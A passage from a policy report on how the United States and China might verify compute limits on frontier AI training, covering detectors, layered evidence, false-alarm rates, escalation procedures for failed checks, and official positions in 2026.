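None of these detectors solves the problem of hidden reinforcement learning. A chip that produces rollouts is doing inference, so its activity may look normal. The weight updates that would reveal the run could take place in a secret data centre, where the verifier has no meter.

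### What the measures reveal

Most of these measures reveal far less about the model than a training log does, but more about how the site operates.

| Measure | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|
| Link limits | How much data moves between servers, and when |
| Memory wipes | How much memory the machines have and where it is |
| Accounting for chip time | The number of working chips, how busy they are, and how demand changes |
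| Power measurements | When the site is busy, idle or under repair, and perhaps details of the models |

A rival could use this information to estimate a company's sales or notice a sudden increase in military use. Recomputing outputs is the exception, because whoever runs the check needs the weights and the users' messages.

Power measurements could also expose details of the model. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic field. Their own probe took about 200,000 readings per second, and a rival that kept them all might learn something similar. The detector needs only 25 summary figures for every five seconds, so a device that both sides had inspected could calculate these on site, delete the raw readings and send out only the alarms.

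## What the United States and China might accept

Each of these schemes requires the other government to admit inspectors, accept a foreign device, or at least deliver hashes regularly. Researchers in both countries have begun to discuss terms the two governments might accept. So far, neither government lets the other check a training run.

### A paper with authors from both countries

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), has twelve American, Chinese and European authors. The Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation in AI safety, published it on 24 November. The paper examines how governments could turn broad goals into claims specific enough to check. For example, they could replace "keep AI research under control", which is too vague to check, with "no run on this cluster used more than 10²⁵ operations".

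Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking such claims. For a compute limit, they would probably look like this:

- **Oversight-based verification.** People do most of the checking. Inspectors count chips, read maintenance records and interview staff.
- **Proof-based verification.** The developer supplies evidence that outsiders can test, such as a committed training log or a zero-knowledge proof.
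- **Infrastructure-based verification.** Equipment in the data centre, such as network taps, power meters or features of the chips, records what the cluster does.

The paper calls the approaches complementary, and each leaves gaps that another can fill. Shih and colleagues note that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research, testing and talks with authorities and industry. They also discuss how to organise research on verification so that both countries trust it. If one country developed a scheme alone, the other would be as suspicious of it as of a chip whose root key belongs to a rival's company.

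*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws on lessons from earlier cooperation, particularly nuclear arms control. It warns that AI researchers often confuse two forms of nuclear verification. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In the second, states check each other under arms control treaties, with rules negotiated for each treaty. A compute limit between the United States and China would fall in the second category. Verification under these treaties has ranged from the very intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles to the test ban treaty's remote monitoring stations.

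The closest precedent for joint research is probably the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI version could use a model whose weights and methods are already public, so neither country would need to bring a secret one. Each country would train a small copy on its own cluster, the other would try to verify the run, and a team from each side would try to cheat.

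### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide the evidence more finely than Shih and colleagues do. They propose six largely independent layers, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
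| Network taps | Analysts compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Re-runs confirm the declared work, and the sensors show whether it accounts for the total | Probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
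| Interviews | Investigators look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The others are there in case it fails. Suppose that each of the six layers has only a 30% chance of detecting a given violation. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%.

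Some of these layers share weak points, though. Taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a flaw in that cluster could disable both and lower the chance of detection to 76%. If the violators are also a small, loyal team that neither whistleblowing nor interviews would expose, only two layers remain and the chance falls to 51%. Using separate clusters built by different people would therefore strengthen a treaty more than adding another sensor that relies on the same cluster.

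Additional layers also produce more false alarms. If each of the six layers gives a false alarm in 5% of the years in which a state complies, at least one will do so in about 26% of those years.

### What could be ready first

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how soon the main mechanisms could work. They counted the time needed for technical research from the start of serious work.

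| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately |
| Limits on the links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology |
| One version of FlexHEG, added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test |
| On-chip logging of weights | One to five years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | One to six years |

Two years later, FlexHEG is still at the research stage, though the estimate may yet prove right about the amount of work.

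Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even very soon, given substantial political will and the participation of the monitored countries. They mainly argue that access can often replace technology. For example, they doubt that power readings alone can classify a hostile state's computing, but think the readings might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could collect correctly labelled examples. Kimpson's later power monitor depends on such labelled recordings.

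Baker and colleagues are more cautious about how soon verification could work. They expect that a determined state could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research has advanced substantially, and that the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance sooner. The two papers disagree most about whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart consider these likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear.

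Whistleblowers are more useful for finding hidden sites than for checking how an acknowledged site trained its models. A large secret data centre needs many builders and technicians, but perhaps only a few engineers have to know that someone has altered a training log on a declared cluster. If 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%.

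Speed also conflicts with secrecy. Scher and Thiergart's quickest options require inspectors to enter data centres, and some work better if the inspectors can read code. Baker and colleagues prioritise methods that protect models, data and code, but these take longer to develop. Governments are more likely to wait for methods that reveal less, although a crisis might persuade them to accept the inspectors.

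### When an honest cluster fails a check

All of these plans assume that the verifier can tell a forged record from a software fault or a flipped bit (a stored 0 that has turned into a 1), but from outside, all three appear only as hashes that don't match.

Even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms if the number of checks is large.

| Honest checks that fail | False alarms in a million checks | False alarms in a year, at a million checks a day |
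|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 365,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 36,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3,650 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 365 |

Real chips would probably fall in the middle of this range. If a check covers one chip-hour of training, an error can occur either in that hour or in the hour spent repeating it. At the error rates Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, a million checks would produce 20 to 200 false alarms, not counting any caused by software faults.

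The verifier can't ignore a normal number of failures. Suppose it expects 100 false alarms and the prover has forged one record in 100,000. About ten forged records would turn up in the sample, so the total would be around 110. Chance often moves the total by 10 or 20 in either direction, so the count wouldn't reveal the forgery. If the verifier treated every failure as a forgery, it would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

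A bug in widely used software would be worse. If a faulty driver altered every result on 5% of the chips, 50,000 of the million checks would fail even though the site had broken no rule.

### From a repeat check to fuller disclosure

Cankaya proposes that unexplained mismatches should lead step by step to deeper disclosure, but doesn't specify the steps. With the guarded facility and the records described earlier, they could be as follows.

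1. **Repeat the check.** The facility re-runs the record on another machine of the same type. If it now passes, the fault was in the facility, and the prover has disclosed nothing.
2. **Check the inputs.** Staff confirm that the prover delivered the right files and that the machines used the recorded kernels, settings and software versions.
3. **Measure the damage.** The facility starts again from the next recorded snapshot. If the later stretches pass, the problem affects only one stretch. It can also run the agreed tests on both the recorded weights and the re-run weights, because a forged stretch would usually have some purpose that might show up as a difference in the model's abilities.
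4. **Look for a pattern.** The facility checks more records from the same chips, software version and training run. A defective chip should cause failures in whatever work it did, and a software fault should appear wherever that version ran. Failures confined to one training run are more suspicious.
5. **Examine the evidence under guard.** The prover hands over the suspect chip, or explains the code and data behind the failed stretch to a team from both countries. The team works inside the facility and reports only an agreed conclusion.
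6. **Refer the case to the governments.** A joint commission decides whether to ask for interviews, an inspection or a halt to the cluster's work.

The last step has a precedent in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to discuss compliance, including ambiguous situations.

Suppose a million checks produce 100 false alarms, and half of them are faults in the re-run that disappear at step 1. If steps 2 to 4 explain nine tenths of the rest, five cases reach step 5. If the joint team solves four of those, one reaches the governments. This workload would be manageable with a million checks a month. With a million a day, the prover would have to open secret records about 150 times a month, and the commission would receive about 30 disputes. A treaty would do better to limit checks to the number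 needed for a good chance of detection, which may be only a few thousand, than to run as many as the machines can handle.

Some cases will never be explained, so the parties also need a rule for those. If an honest state produces one unexplained case per round on average, it has about a 0.4% chance of producing five or more. An alarm set at five would produce a false accusation about once in 23 years if rounds were monthly, but more than once a year if they were daily. A cheating state could stay below the threshold by forging only a few records. That is far too few to hide a forbidden run, but it might be enough to hide a small change to the training data.

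Such rules work only if governments accept that some doubt is normal. Panda advises against designing verification around the worst case, but a government will find this advice hard to follow when it believes a rival may be close to a model that would give it a decisive advantage. The parties should therefore use results from joint tests to agree on the error rates and thresholds before the first real check.

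### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that rivals should do this research together, because each could learn something useful from it. For example, Baker and colleagues list estimating how fully a cluster could use its chips for a given task as an open problem, and whoever solves it learns a good deal about efficient training. Research on attacking verification equipment is even more sensitive, since a method for breaking a secure enclave in a treaty test would also work on enclaves that protect a company's models.

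*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares research areas by whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It finds that verification mechanisms are among the more suitable areas. Researchers can reduce the risk further by testing on published models and older chips. To test whether the equipment withstands attacks, each country could use its own team and report only the result. This would keep the team's methods secret, but the other country could not confirm how hard the team had tried.

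A tap installed for monitoring can also be used for spying, and a device that can block traffic could shut down a rival's data centre. Governments could also use the equipment against domestic companies. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would restrict verification to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, closely examine and limit the taps and sensors, and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

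The limit on scale protects universities and small companies, but evaders could get around it by spreading their chips across small sites. Rahman's simulated evader used sites of only 50 chips, far below the thousands that Baker and colleagues have in mind. Baker and colleagues' framework includes a search for large, scattered collections of chips, so inspectors would still need some information about small sites. A registry of chip sales would be less open to abuse than monitoring equipment installed in every university.

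The most practical difficulty is that a state may refuse foreign equipment in its data centres. China's dispute with Nvidia over the H20 shows how quickly suspicion of foreign chips can arise. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes avoiding this problem by having each side rely only on its own chips. The monitoring system is meant to leave the site no less secure than before, which is probably the least that either government would demand.

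Even that kind of design puts a verifier's device on the prover's premises, and a security service may still reject it. Zero-knowledge proofs come closest to meeting that objection, but they are years away from being practical for large training runs. Until then, the choice is mostly between foreign devices and foreign inspectors. Each government would have to accept any intrusion it demanded of the other, which gives both a reason to keep their demands modest.

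### Official positions in December 2026

According to IFP, an American think tank, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the US government to be able to slow the automation of AI research in particular. IFP recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

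Verifying a slower pace of automated research would be harder than enforcing a compute cap. Much of the work could consist of small experiments well below the cap, and random checks usually miss one forbidden experiment among many permitted ones. The signatories' demand is still useful for compute limits, because both would need the same logs, taps and trusted clusters.

Chinese leaders have spoken in favour of AI safety, though in general terms. In July, President Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to it, according to CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Dong Ting, who works at the centre, goes much further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). She argues that the two countries should build technical systems that make political trust less necessary, rather than wait for that trust to develop. Under her proposal, scientists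 from China, the United States and elsewhere would agree on tests and on independent checks that reveal neither weights nor trade secrets.

Dong also writes that an American scheme would be unwelcome because Beijing sees an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models as serving those companies. Washington, she adds, is little reassured by Chinese pledges that outsiders cannot verify. She wants checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, and expects deliberate attempts to evade them. Her position is close to that of Shih and colleagues. Both texts suggest that Chinese experts would take part in serious work on verification, but neither commits the Chinese government to anything.

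American officials have been less specific about verification. When asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to argue for better ways to check what rivals do. Reliable checks would remove one of Vance's reasons for doubt, but the wish to stay ahead would remain.

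Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted afterwards that only China had announced it as a formal result. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), the talks produced a proposal for a system to report AI incidents that threaten national security.

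Later that month, the presidents agreed in Washington to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold the next session of the dialogue in November, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The channel could help when a check fails, since either side could ask about an anomaly before accusing the other, but by itself it gives neither side any information about the other's training runs. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would need at least a way to show that the tested model and the released model have the same weights, which is much easier than verifying how a developer trained them.

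Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Verifying training runs would hardly help to check compliance, because the same weights can be used in a system that waits for an officer's approval and in one that doesn't.

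Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead, and that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had tightened export restrictions a few days earlier. These restrictions could hinder verification, because a facility that re-runs American training needs the same chips as the original cluster. If the facility were in China and the run had used anything newer than an H200, Washington would have to make an exception to its export rules.

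Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. A July article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible at present. It recommends that each country reduce the risks in its own interest, whatever the other does, while the two keep talking. Under that approach, American and Chinese regulators could each start by testing logs, taps and re-runs on their own companies. By the time a treaty became possible, both would know how often a compliant cluster fails these checks.
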